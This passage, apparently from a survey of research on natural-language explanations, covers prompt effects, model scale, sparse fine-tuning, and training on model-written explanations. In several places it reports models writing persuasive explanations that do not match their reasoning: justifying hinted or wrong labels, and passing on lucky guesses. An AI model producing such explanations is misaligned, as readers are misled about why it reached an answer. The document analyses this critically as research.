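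Marasović and colleagues conclude that question answering is the best prompt type, but their comparison changes both the prompt and the model. On T5, question-answering prompts did no better than prompts that imitated the nearest pretraining task. The gain came with the switch to UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training on question answering, and was mostly on ComVE. The extra training therefore probably mattered more than the form of the prompt.

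Small changes in prompt wording also had large effects. Naming the two sentences "premise:" and "hypothesis:" in the e-SNLI prompt for UnifiedQA raised accuracy from 40.7% to 75.0%. Naming the two sentences in ComVE raised accuracy from 50.6%, no better than guessing, to 67.3%.

It is hard to classify the relation between two sentences without knowing which is which. The names "premise" and "hypothesis" may also have helped because T5's format for MNLI uses the same two words, so they could signal a task the model had already been trained on. Listing the possible answers as well, however, lowered accuracy on e-SNLI from 75.0% to 69.3%.

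### From 200 million to 175 billion parameters

Marasović and colleagues then trained three sizes of T5 for e-SNLI and of UnifiedQA for the other tasks, and compared them with GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI.

They used in-context learning with GPT-3 instead of fine-tuning it. The prompt contained solved examples followed by a new input, and the model continued the pattern. Between 28 and 45 of the 48 examples fitted into the prompt. Testing one prompt cost $1,050, so they did not search for a good one, and they tested GPT-3 on 18 examples per split instead of 350.

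Crowdworkers rated 360 explanations per model and task, all for correctly labelled examples, on the same 0-to-100 scale as in *e-ViL*. Each cell gives label accuracy first and plausibility second.

| Task | Base (200 million) | Large (770 million) | 3B (2.8 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 79.2% / 16.7 | 84.8% / 32.7 | 87.4% / 41.6 | 65.4% / 42.4 | 77.4 |
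| ECQA | 41.4% / 25.5 | 57.2% / 30.3 | 65.9% / 34.2 | 60.6% / 45.1 | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 67.3% / 13.8 | 81.3% / 25.6 | 89.0% / 33.4 | 74.0% / 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 67.5% / 58.0 | 71.1% / 61.8 | 71.7% / 64.2 | 74.2% / 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 63.9% / 28.5 | 73.6% / 37.6 | 78.5% / 43.4 | 68.6% / 50.6 | 76.3 |

Within the T5 family, larger models did better on both measures on every task, but GPT-3's explanations still scored an average of 25.7 points below the human ones. (The paper's conclusion misprints this gap as 27.7.) The Base model scored 13.8 on ComVE, far below the 48.5 that Yordanov and colleagues reached with a model of the same size and abundant labels, although the two studies used different rating rules.

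These scores are out of date. The GPT-3 version was an early beta of InstructGPT, and both it and T5 are several generations old. The comparison is still useful because it suggests something about how labelling and explaining are related.

### Better labels, worse explanations

The 3B model labelled more examples correctly than GPT-3 on every task except SBIC, but GPT-3's explanations scored higher on all four tasks. Selection could account for some of GPT-3's lead, since raters saw only explanations of correct labels and GPT-3 may have got only the easier items right. In the most extreme case, the 3B model's explanations would be worthless on every item that only it labelled correctly. Leaving out those items would raise its score to about 40 on ComVE and 37 on ECQA, still below GPT-3's 42.2 and 45.1. On e-SNLI, GPT-3's lead is less than a point and could easily be due to chance or selection.

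A plausible reading is that accuracy depends partly on learning a dataset's conventions, while explaining depends more on general knowledge and fluent writing. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from e-SNLI. An older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The correct label is entailment, but Qwen2.5-72B, a much newer model, chose neutral and explained that he could be sweeping inside a building. The explanation is sensible, and the model's label is wrong only because the crowdworkers assumed he was outdoors, which is more likely.

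Fine-tuning works well for learning such conventions because every update moves the model towards the dataset's labels. T5 also had a head start on e-SNLI because its earlier training included MNLI labels.

But the two models differ in size, pretraining and method of learning, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of these mattered. GPT-3's prompt also fit ComVE poorly, because GPT-3 was prompted to pick the sentence that makes more sense, while the human explanations are about why the other sentence makes none. Despite its better explanations, GPT-3 was hardly more useful overall. Accuracy multiplied by plausibility averages about 35 for GPT-3 and 34 for the 3B model.

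### What the averages hide

Explanations of entailment improved least as models got larger. The Large model, the 3B model and GPT-3 all scored about 27 on these, while human explanations scored 63.5. For neutral pairs, the same three models scored 33.9, 46.8 and 66.0.

Like the crowdworkers who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI, the models often explain only one part of an entailed hypothesis. In an example from Solano and colleagues, the premise is that number 13 kicks a ball towards the goal, and the hypothesis is that a player is trying to score. The fully fine-tuned model's explanation was "number 13 is a player", which leaves out the attempt to score.

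SBIC has the opposite problem, because half of its explanations are too easy. For inoffensive posts, all the models learned to produce the stock sentence, which only restates the label, and raters gave it between 92 and 97 out of 100. On offensive posts, the 3B model scored 33.8, GPT-3 52.6 and human explanations 64.9. Counting only the offensive posts in SBIC lowers the averages over the four tasks to 35.8 for the 3B model, 45.6 for GPT-3 and 72.6 for human explanations.

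The ECQA ratings are unreliable for a different reason. The researchers measured how far the three raters agreed with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For GPT-3's explanations, kappa was only 0.12 on ECQA, compared with 0.73 on ComVE.

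On the other tasks, raters had to choose the correct label before they could rate an explanation. The researchers dropped this step for ECQA because they could not train crowdworkers well enough to pick the best of several likely answers. People who disagree about the right answer will probably also disagree about whether an explanation justifies it. GPT-3's average of 45.1 may be less precise than the large number of ratings suggests, because raters may not have been judging the same thing.

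### Updating a small part of the weights

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Solano and colleagues therefore tested SparseFit, a sparse fine-tuning method that updates some of a model's components and freezes the rest. They tried 62 choices of one or two components on FEB, with the same 48 training examples and 60 splits.

The best trade-off came from updating the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers passed between layers, and the query matrices in the self-attention layers. In self-attention, the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each token's vector $h_i$:

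$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i$$

Leaving out terms for word position, the output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^\top k_l)}$$

Updating only $W_Q$ changes how much each token attends to the others within a layer, but not their value vectors. The query matrices and normalisation weights together make up 6.84% of T5-Large, or about 50 million parameters.

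| Weights updated in T5-Large | Share of weights | Average accuracy | BERTScore, zero for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 73.3% | 67.7 |
| Queries and layer normalisation | 6.84% | 70.1% | 63.7 |
| Queries | 6.82% | 70.0% | 63.1 |
| Keys | 6.82% | 31.3% | 4.9 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.02% | 45.0% | 0.1 |

Updating only 6.84% of the weights lowered accuracy by about three points. Updating the key matrices worked far worse than updating the query matrices, which is odd because the two play similar roles. The attention weights depend only on $q_i^\top k_j = h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$, so a change to either matrix can alter them. The researchers used the same learning rate for every component, and it may have suited the query matrices better. If so, the result reflects this training setup more than any property of queries.

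Two annotators, one of them an author, rated about 30 explanations per method and task. Fine-tuning only the queries and layer normalisation scored 42.1 on average, against 36.9 for full fine-tuning. If the scores vary as much as those in FEB, this five-point difference could easily be due to chance. On ECQA, the sparse method scored lower than full fine-tuning (31.3 against 41.9). With either method, roughly half of the explanations did not justify the answer.

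### What the 48 examples teach

Updating only the layer normalisation weights gave a low average score, but the model failed in different ways on different datasets. On e-SNLI, it reached 86.6% accuracy, higher than with full fine-tuning (84.8%), but generated no explanations. On SBIC, its accuracy was 0.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been generating something other than the two labels.

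Solano and colleagues suggest that this model reverts to what T5 had learned from MNLI, which was to output a label and stop. The training settings support this, because AdamW, the training algorithm, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00003 and 300 steps, a weight could move by only about 0.009, so this version was nearly the same as the original T5.

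If so, T5 learned little or nothing about labelling e-SNLI pairs from the 48 examples. It mainly learned to add "because" and an explanation after the label. FEB's e-SNLI results would therefore be few-shot only for explanations.

Solano and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which is about ten times larger than T5-Large, on the same data. Its accuracy on e-SNLI was 34.9% with full fine-tuning and 40.1% with sparse fine-tuning, while guessing gives 33.3%. The 48 examples were not enough to teach it the task, though the settings may have suited Llama badly.

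The model's explanations nevertheless improved under sparse fine-tuning. Annotators gave them an average score of 63.3 over the four tasks, compared with 36.1 under full fine-tuning. On ComVE, the score rose from 40.0 to 70.0. Annotators again rated only correctly labelled examples, so the e-SNLI part of the average mostly covers examples the model labelled correctly by chance.

### Explanations in the prompt

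In-context learning removes the need to choose which weights to update. A few example explanations in the prompt can show a model how to explain, and researchers hoped that these explanations would also make its labels more accurate. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested this on e-SNLI with 32 examples per prompt. The table shows label accuracy with and without explanations in the examples. OPT is an openly available model similar in size to GPT-3, and text-davinci-002 is a successor to InstructGPT.

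| Model | No explanations | Explanation after the label | Explanation before the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0% | 43.4% | 39.3% |
| GPT-3 | 43.3% | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| InstructGPT | 56.8% | 59.4% | 41.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 75.6% |

Explaining before labeling lowered accuracy for the three weaker models, including by 15 points for InstructGPT, and raised it only for the strongest model. When the explanation comes first, the model has to base its label on it, even if the explanation is poor. Explaining after labeling avoids this, although the example explanations in the prompt can still affect the label.

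Ye and Durrett also judged whether InstructGPT's explanations supported its labels when it gave the label first. In one run, 98.8% of the explanations did, although only 62.0% of the labels were correct. The model was much better at justifying a label it had already given than at choosing the correct one.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 newer models, with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters, on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, with ten examples in each prompt. Within each family, larger models labelled more accurately. Models with only language pretraining needed example explanations to produce coherent ones, but instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, could explain even when the examples contained only labels.

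*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the same three tasks but mostly gives its models no examples, even though they all have fewer than 10 billion parameters. For tasks like these, researchers no longer have to collect explanations just to get a model to produce them. Some still fine-tune models, as Sun did with T5 on e-SNLI in 2026.

None of this gives a modern figure to set beside GPT-3's plausibility of 50.6, since Siegel and colleagues measured faithfulness instead.

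### What example explanations add in 2026

Even if a model can explain without examples, written explanations might still be worth collecting to improve its labels. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models and Mistral-7B, none of which was a leading model by 2026. Each prompt contained six examples that the model had got wrong without help. The explanations came from people, the model itself or one of two OpenAI models.

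The table gives label accuracy averaged over the four models. SNARKS tests whether a model can recognise sarcasm, and Boolean expressions are short logic formulas that the model must evaluate.

| Prompt | ECQA | e-SNLI | SNARKS | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six examples, no explanations | 79.1% | 72.4% | 58.7% | 67.1% |
| With human explanations | 77.3% | 72.6% | none available | none available |
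| With the model's own explanations | 75.3% | 71.1% | 55.6% | 87.7% |
| With explanations by GPT-4o-mini | 79.9% | 70.1% | 80.1% | 90.0% |
| With explanations by o3-mini | 78.0% | 60.8% | 81.4% | 91.6% |
| No examples, step-by-step reasoning | 75.6% | 59.1% | 75.2% | 80.6% |

On the two tasks that FEB also uses, even the best explanations raised accuracy by less than a point. These gains are too small to distinguish from zero, since the test pools contained only 310 ECQA questions and 168 e-SNLI pairs. Human explanations, the most expensive kind, slightly lowered accuracy on ECQA.

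The large gains are on SNARKS and Boolean expressions. Step-by-step reasoning without any examples also helped a lot on both, so much of the benefit may come from getting the model to work through the problem, which requires no human-written explanations.

The drop to 60.8% on e-SNLI with o3-mini's explanations comes largely from one model, Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy fell from 73.5% to 43.5%. The instructions for generating the explanations are a likely cause. For e-SNLI, Dhaini and colleagues asked for a sentence that connects the premise to the hypothesis without hinting at the label. A sentence that follows this instruction cannot show why the label is correct, which is the purpose of an e-SNLI explanation. The instructions for the other datasets had no such restriction.

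Shuffling the human explanations so that each accompanied the wrong example lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by 10.6 points compared with matched explanations. On ECQA, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so the models apparently made little use of the question-specific information in those explanations.

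## Explanations written by language models as training data

A language model that can explain answers without fine-tuning can also write explanations for other models to train on. People then need to write only the few examples in its prompt. The published methods follow the same three steps:

1. A language model writes one or more candidate explanations for each example.
2. A person, a rule or a classifier rejects some of the candidates.
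3. A model trains on the rest as it would on human explanations.

The second step is important because the training loss treats every explanation in the data as correct. In Brahman and colleagues' data, most explanations that passed the classifier did not explain the label.

The model that writes the explanations can be stronger than the model trained on them, or one model can do both, which is called self-training. Some datasets consist of such explanations, such as e-FEVER, in which GPT-3 explains the verdicts of fact-checks. The methods differ most in how they select explanations, using human judgement, the correct label or the scores of other models.

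### Judging explanations instead of writing them

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues had people judge GPT-3's explanations instead of writing their own. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 solved examples with explanations, then a new example with its correct label. In one NLI example, the premise is that a dog carries an object in the snow, and the hypothesis is that a dog is asleep in its dog house. GPT-3 generated the explanation "A dog cannot carry something while asleep" for why the two contradict each other.

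The solved examples came from a pool of 115. The researchers first used crowdworkers' explanations, then replaced them with their own carefully written ones. Three raters compared GPT-3's explanation with the human one for each of 250 test items per dataset. Each cell gives the share of choices that favored GPT-3's explanation, followed by the share that favored the human one. The rest were ties.

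| Human explanations from | Crowdworkers' explanations in the prompt | Researchers' explanations in the prompt | Researchers' explanations and a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% / 20.3% | 78.9% / 7.2% | 93.5% / 2.9% |
| ECQA | 34.4% / 52.7% | 45.7% / 44.5% | 70.1% / 19.9% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% / 63.6% | 40.7% / 49.6% | 43.2% / 49.9% |

Better examples in the prompt helped on all three datasets. When the prompt contained CoS-E explanations, GPT-3 reproduced that dataset's misspelled sentence about rivers and valleys.

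The 70.1% figure makes the win over ECQA look clearer than it is. ECQA explanations also rule out the wrong answers, but the raters did not see those answers and so had little reason to value this. The raters also agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance.

The last column uses an acceptability filter, a classifier that predicts whether readers would accept an explanation. To train it, the researchers had GPT-3 write five explanations for each of about 1,000 examples per task: its most probable output and four random samples. Three people marked each explanation as acceptable or not, and the researchers fine-tuned T0-3B, a three-billion-parameter relative of T5, on these judgements. At test time, the filter scores five new explanations and selects the one with the highest score.

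The next table shows how often all three judges accepted the explanation chosen in this way and in others.

| How one of the five was chosen | Commonsense questions | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Most probable according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that sees only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Filter trained on one judgement per explanation | 57.4% | 38.5% |
| Filter trained on three judgements per explanation | 59.9% | 38.7% |
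| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The filter beat GPT-3's own probabilities by seven or eight points. It did nearly as well with one judgement per explanation (about 5,000 in total) as with three.

In one example, the question is where there would be an auditorium with only one person speaking, and the answer is a university campus. GPT-3's most probable explanation was about auditoriums and lectures but did not mention a campus. The filter selected a different explanation, that campuses often use their auditoriums for lectures. In general, the explanations it selected added more information and supported the label better than GPT-3's most probable ones, but were less grammatical.

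If only two of the three judges have to accept an explanation, rather than all three, the filter chose an acceptable explanation for 85.8% of the commonsense questions and 60.3% of the NLI pairs.

A filter may be more useful for building datasets than these figures suggest. A system that explains its answers to users has to show an explanation for every input, but someone building a dataset can discard an example if all five candidates score badly. But the researchers did not train an explainer on the filtered explanations, so their results measure how much readers like the explanations, not how well a model learns from them.

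### Keeping explanations that lead to the right answer

Most datasets already have labels, and checking a predicted label against the correct one is free. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, selected explanations this way. They trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on 9,741 five-choice commonsense questions, starting from only ten written explanations. STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", repeats four steps:

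1. With the ten explained examples in its prompt, the model writes an explanation and then an answer for every question.
2. The researchers keep the explanations that end in the correct answer.
3. For the other questions, they add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and the model tries again. If it reaches the hinted answer, they keep the explanation and remove the hint from the training example.
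4. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they kept, and use the result in the next round.

They stop when accuracy no longer improves.

| Model | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, ten explained examples in the prompt | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0% |

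Training on its own explanations made GPT-J nearly as accurate as a much larger model. But much of the gain without hints came from keeping the ten examples in the input during fine-tuning. When the researchers left the examples out, accuracy was 69.9% with hints and 60.9% without hints, the latter hardly better than training on answers only.

Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after STaR training. They were 30% more likely to prefer the later explanations to the earlier ones, and 74% more likely to prefer the later explanations to the human-written ones in CoS-E. CoS-E is a low standard, since many of its explanations are poor.

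Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR without hints approximates a standard reinforcement-learning method. Let $\hat{z}$ and $\hat{y}$ be the model's explanation and answer. The gradient of its expected number of correct answers, $J$, is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat{z},\hat{y} \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{z}, \hat{y} \mid x_i)\big]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y_i)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so failed attempts have no effect. The objective does not measure the quality of the explanation, and neither do the label-only losses that would allow a model to write "red" for entailment.

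STaR's explanations stay readable because GPT-J can already write English, the prompt shows it ten explanations, and every round of training restarts from the original weights. But when the researchers sampled more varied attempts at arithmetic problems and kept those with correct answers, the written steps gradually became meaningless.

### Explanations of lucky guesses

A correct answer is weak evidence that the explanation is good, because the model may have guessed. If it picks one of $k$ labels at random, the answer is correct with probability $1/k$, and the explanation passes whatever its quality. With $n$ independent tries, the probability that at least one passes is

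$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

The share of kept explanations that accompany lucky guesses depends on how often the model can solve the question. Before training, GPT-J answered 36.6% of the five-choice questions correctly. If it solved some and guessed at random on the rest, it solved about 21% and got another 16% right by luck. Lucky guesses would then account for 43% of the explanations kept in the first round without hints. The table extends this calculation to two labels and to four tries, again for a model that solves 21% of the examples.

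| | Two labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| A guess passes on one try | 50% | 20% |
| A guess passes at least once in four tries | 94% | 59% |
| Share of kept explanations from guesses, one try | 66% | 43% |
| Share of kept explanations from guesses, four tries | 78% | 69% |

More tries therefore make the dataset larger but worse. Most examples that the model can solve pass on the first try, so further tries mostly add examples that it cannot solve.

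These are rough estimates. Models rarely guess at random, and Zelikman and colleagues note that simple cues, such as which answer is closest in meaning to the question, give about 30% accuracy on these questions. An explanation of a lucky guess can also be reasonable. Lucky guesses make up a smaller share of correct answers as the model improves, and at 72.5% accuracy the same calculation puts that share below 10%.

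But an explanation can also be bad when the answer isn't a guess. Zelikman and colleagues published several bad explanations that ended in the right answer. One question was what a small dog is likely to be barking up when a squirrel has run up to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer is "tree". For a question about what someone might get from learning about science, its explanation for "increased knowledge" was that learning about science would increase knowledge.

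Arithmetic is safer in this respect because a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong sum and a guess is almost never right. Zelikman and colleagues warn that the method is poorly suited to tasks with two labels, and they say that filtering out bad reasoning in such tasks is an open problem.

### A rare outcome with two labels

*CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) selected explanations by whether the prediction written with them was correct, on tasks with only two possible labels. In the main task, a model reads a patient's hospital discharge note and predicts whether the patient will die within 30 days. A language model with eight billion parameters wrote an explanation and a prediction for each note, with up to five tries. The researchers kept the first explanation that had the right format and the correct label, and discarded the example if all five tries failed. A model that guessed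 at random would get the correct label within five tries for 97% of the notes.

The writer did not guess at random, because it nearly always predicted survival. The researchers report what happened to the 7,505 patients in their development set:

| | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,203 | 302 |
| Discarded after five tries | 101 (1.4%) | 138 (45.7%) |
| Kept | 7,102 | 164 |

Selecting explanations by label also distorts the mix of labels. Deaths fell from 4.0% of the examples to 2.3%, although they are the cases the model most needs to learn about. For survivors, passing the test is weak evidence of a good explanation, since a writer that predicted survival for everyone would pass on all of them.

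Yoon and colleagues point out that discarding examples can also be right. They imagine a patient who leaves hospital in stable condition and dies in a car crash on the way home. No one could predict this death from the note, so a model forced to explain it would have to invent a medical reason. But giving the model five tries already pushes it somewhat toward inventing one, because a single prediction of death is enough to keep the explanation.

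They then trained a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, to output both a probability of death and a written explanation. When they trained it only to classify, its text eventually turned into strings of unrelated word fragments. Training it on the explanations as well prevented this.

The model gave a higher probability of death to a patient who died than to a survivor in 85.86% of pairs, against 85.82% for a small network trained without explanations. The researchers did not compare ways of selecting explanations, so it is unclear how much the result was affected by keeping explanations that passed by luck and discarding cases of patients who died.

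### Giving the model the answer

Giving the model the correct label avoids discarding hard examples. STaR does this after a failed attempt, and the GPT-3 prompts do it from the start. But checking the model's answer against the label then rejects very few explanations, because the model can copy the label.

STaR produced a clear example in an experiment where the researchers left some hints in the training data. The question was where Billy might have been while he drank coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The dataset's answer is "train station", but "airport" is also a choice. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, but concluded that the answer was "train station". This explanation would pass because its final answer matches the dataset's, even though its reasoning supports "airport".

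A more fluent model would write a better argument for the train station, and that argument would be harder to catch. On its own, the GPT-3 model used in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration* correctly predicted only 50.8% of the labels for commonsense questions and 46% for NLI pairs. Given the correct labels, it wrote explanations that readers found about equally acceptable whether or not it would have predicted the label. On commonsense questions, however, its explanations supported the label less well when its own prediction had been wrong.

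That experiment used only the dataset's own labels. But if a model can justify a label it would not have chosen, it can probably also justify a mistake in the dataset. Ye and Durrett's results also suggest this, since nearly all of InstructGPT's explanations supported the labels it chose, including the many wrong ones. A researcher who supplies labels from a dataset with 5% errors may therefore get persuasive explanations for most of those errors. Without the hint, the model would disagree with some of the wrong labels, and the label test would remove those examples.

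### Selection by other models

In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) selected explanations without using labels. They trained a small model on the 48 examples provided for each task in the FEB benchmark, then had it label and explain up to 350 new inputs. A selection step kept the most convincing outputs, and they retrained the original model on these and the 48 human-written examples.

The method relies on a link between plausibility and accuracy. When people judged 350 outputs per task, convincing explanations came with correct labels much more often than unconvincing ones. There were exceptions. For example, one explanation argued persuasively that a man relaxing at home was on the couch, when the correct answer was the bed. But if most convincing explanations come with correct labels, selecting for plausibility also selects for accuracy.

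To score plausibility, Chen and colleagues turned each output into a natural language inference (NLI) problem. For ComVE, they used the explanation as the premise and the supposedly nonsensical sentence as the hypothesis. A high probability of contradiction suggests a good explanation, as when "you can't drive a computer" contradicts "i drove my computer to the gas station". For e-SNLI, they added the explanation to the original premise and used the probability of the predicted label as the score. They averaged the probabilities from three existing NLI models to decide which outputs to keep.

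The table gives label accuracy before and after this extra training.

| Task | Base (200 million) | Large (770 million) | 3B (2.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 67.3% → 74.1% | 81.3% → 87.2% | 89.0% → 93.7% |
| SBIC | 67.5% → 72.9% | 71.1% → 74.7% | 71.7% → 76.1% |
| e-SNLI | 75.0% → 78.0% | 84.8% → 86.0% | 87.4% → 89.5% |
| ECQA | 41.4% → 39.5% | 57.2% → 57.6% | 65.9% → 70.0% |

Accuracy improved in 11 of 12 cases, all except the smallest model on ECQA. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model forgot some general knowledge during the extra training. Another possible reason is that its accuracy started at only 41.4%, so most of the answers available to the selection step were wrong.

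The selection step uses no labels from the task, but the three NLI models had been trained on several hundred thousand labelled pairs from MultiNLI. On e-SNLI, they can often classify the predicted label as correct or incorrect from the two sentences alone. Part of the gain on e-SNLI may therefore come from this training, regardless of what the explanations contain.

It is also unclear whether the explanations improved. Chen and colleagues report gains in BERTScore, but FEB's version of this measure gives an explanation zero if the predicted label is wrong. For the 3B model on ComVE, the average rose from 81.0 to 85.9. Dividing by accuracy gives the average for correctly labeled examples, which rose only from 91.0 to 91.7, so nearly all the gain comes from better labels. On ECQA, the same model's average for correctly labeled examples fell slightly, from 89.5 to 88.9. People rated only explanations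 the model wrote before the extra training.

### Machine and human explanations as input to a classifier

*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of human and machine explanations as training data. It measures how well models predict a label when they receive an explanation as part of the input, both in training and at test time, whereas the studies above train models to explain.

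The researchers used 840 pairs from e-SNLI and all 750 claims in HealthFC, a dataset in which medical experts judged health claims against published evidence and briefly explained each verdict. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and a model from Mistral each wrote two sets of explanations, one with four human examples in the prompt and one without. The researchers did not select among the explanations.

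Four small pretrained classifiers, including BERT, were trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the rest. Three larger language models received the same explanations in their prompts, without further training. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation. For machine-written explanations, it gives the range over the eight sets.

| Models and dataset | Human explanations | Machine explanations |
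|---|---|---|
| Trained classifiers, e-SNLI | +29.0 | +8.3 to +19.4 |
| Trained classifiers, HealthFC | +2.7 | +3.7 to +7.0 |
| Language models without training, e-SNLI | +15.5 | −15.5 to −7.1 |
| Language models without training, HealthFC | −9.0 | −7.6 to +5.2 |

The researchers conclude that machine explanations are highly competitive with human ones. This is true on HealthFC, but on e-SNLI human explanations were far better. The trained classifiers' advantage on HealthFC is also only one to four points, and it varies by about as much between classifiers.

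Much of that advantage probably comes from the crowdworkers' explanations giving away the answer, as those in e-SNLI usually do, while the language models were instructed not to reveal or hint at the label. The e-SNLI results therefore provide little evidence of whose explanations would be better for teaching a model to explain.

The results show that a model may need training to benefit from machine-written explanations. On e-SNLI, the same explanations that helped every trained classifier on average made the untrained language models worse. The classifiers could learn from 672 examples how much to rely on the explanations, while the language models had to infer this from the prompt.

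### Human notes expanded by a model

A language model can also write explanations by building on what people have written. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, did this to train TELL, a detector of AI-written text that marks suspicious passages and explains why they are suspicious. Existing data included experts' general comments on whole documents, but no explanations tied to particular passages.

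The researchers took 100 documents, each with comments from five experts, and dropped comments shorter than 50 words. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 used the remaining comments to mark and explain specific passages, which produced 316 training examples. GPT-5.5 also wrote up to 2,000 examples without human comments by comparing human texts with AI-edited versions.

TELL mainly learned the format from these examples. After training on them, it ranked an AI-written text above a human one only 63.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 92.7%, using a reward that depended on the correct label and on another language model's rating of how credible each explanation was.

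Creo and Ranganath tested the final explanations against the experts' comments on 200 other documents. TELL won 72.3% of the comparisons, but all five judges were language models. One was GPT-OSS-120B, the model from which the researchers built TELL. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model related to those that wrote TELL's training examples, favoured TELL most, at 78.3%. TELL's explanations were also about a quarter longer than the experts', which may have made them look better supported. The researchers wanted human judges too but could not afford them.

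*Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) similarly starts from human drafts, in this case explanations of how a scene could lead to an unlikely outcome, because a language model's own explanations covered a narrower range of ideas. On a five-point scale of specificity, human explanations averaged 2.29, the model's explanations 3.46, and human explanations revised by GPT-4o 3.63. These scores don't measure correctness, since a model can make a vague explanation more specific by adding a false detail.

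*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) also found that machine explanations lacked variety. Human explanations formed a separate cluster for each scenario, while the model's formed one tight group far from the human ones. After fine-tuning, the average human and model explanations for each scenario were almost identical by an automatic measure of meaning. Averages hide differences between individual explanations, however, so the individual explanations may have been less similar.

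### From writing to checking

When models write the explanations, most of the remaining human work is checking them. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration*, a worker received $0.20 for judging five explanations, which took a little over half a minute. That is four cents per explanation, compared with the $0.30 that Brassard and colleagues first paid for writing one.

Having people check every model-written explanation would save little money. Paying three workers to judge five candidates costs $0.60 per example. They would unanimously accept at least one candidate for 82% of the commonsense questions and 52% of the NLI pairs, so each explained example would cost about $0.73 for commonsense questions and $1.15 for NLI, before fees. That is close to the cost of the human-written explanations in COPA-SSE.

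A trained filter is cheaper because its cost does not grow with the dataset. The 5,000 judgements needed to train one cost about $200 per task, and the filter can then score any number of new explanations for that task. But it is less accurate. All three judges accepted only 57.4% of its choices on commonsense questions and 38.5% on NLI.

Checking an explanation is also quick only when the input is short. A person can read two sentences and an explanation in a few seconds. To check an explanation of why a patient is likely to die, a doctor would have to read the discharge note, which could run to about 5,000 words in the CLSGen experiments. Reading the note would take around 20 minutes, whether the doctor then wrote an explanation or only approved one.

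Yoon and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each explanation was readable and which label it implied. More than 99% of the explanations in the mortality tasks passed both checks. But the model was not given the patient's note, so it could not detect an explanation that was clear and consistent with the label but medically wrong.

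## How well explaining carries over to unseen datasets

Trained models are often used on texts that differ from their training data. Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test of this case. They fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on one dataset with explanations and tested them on 19 others. They used nothing from those 19 datasets to train the models or to choose training examples.

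The test datasets belong to three tasks, all of which fit the format of NLI:

| Task | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| NLI | a sentence or short text | another sentence |
| Fact-checking | evidence | a claim |
| Detecting false summaries | the original article | its summary |

Because the datasets share a format, they test a model on unfamiliar texts more than on unfamiliar tasks. Training on e-SNLI already teaches a model to compare two texts and judge whether one supports the other. Commonsense questions and pronoun problems don't have this form, and earlier transfers from e-SNLI to such tasks worked poorly without any explanations from the target task. Good results on the 19 datasets therefore don't show that a model could explain its answers on any new task.

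### Two sources and five ways to choose examples

The two source datasets were e-SNLI, which has explanations written by crowdworkers, and e-FEVER, which adds explanations to the claims in FEVER. According to *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024), Stammbach and Ash created e-FEVER by having GPT-3 write the explanations from a few examples. Yang and colleagues discarded about 14% of e-FEVER before training on it.

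They trained on 1 to 128 examples per class, or on the full dataset, and compared five ways of choosing the small sets:

- at random
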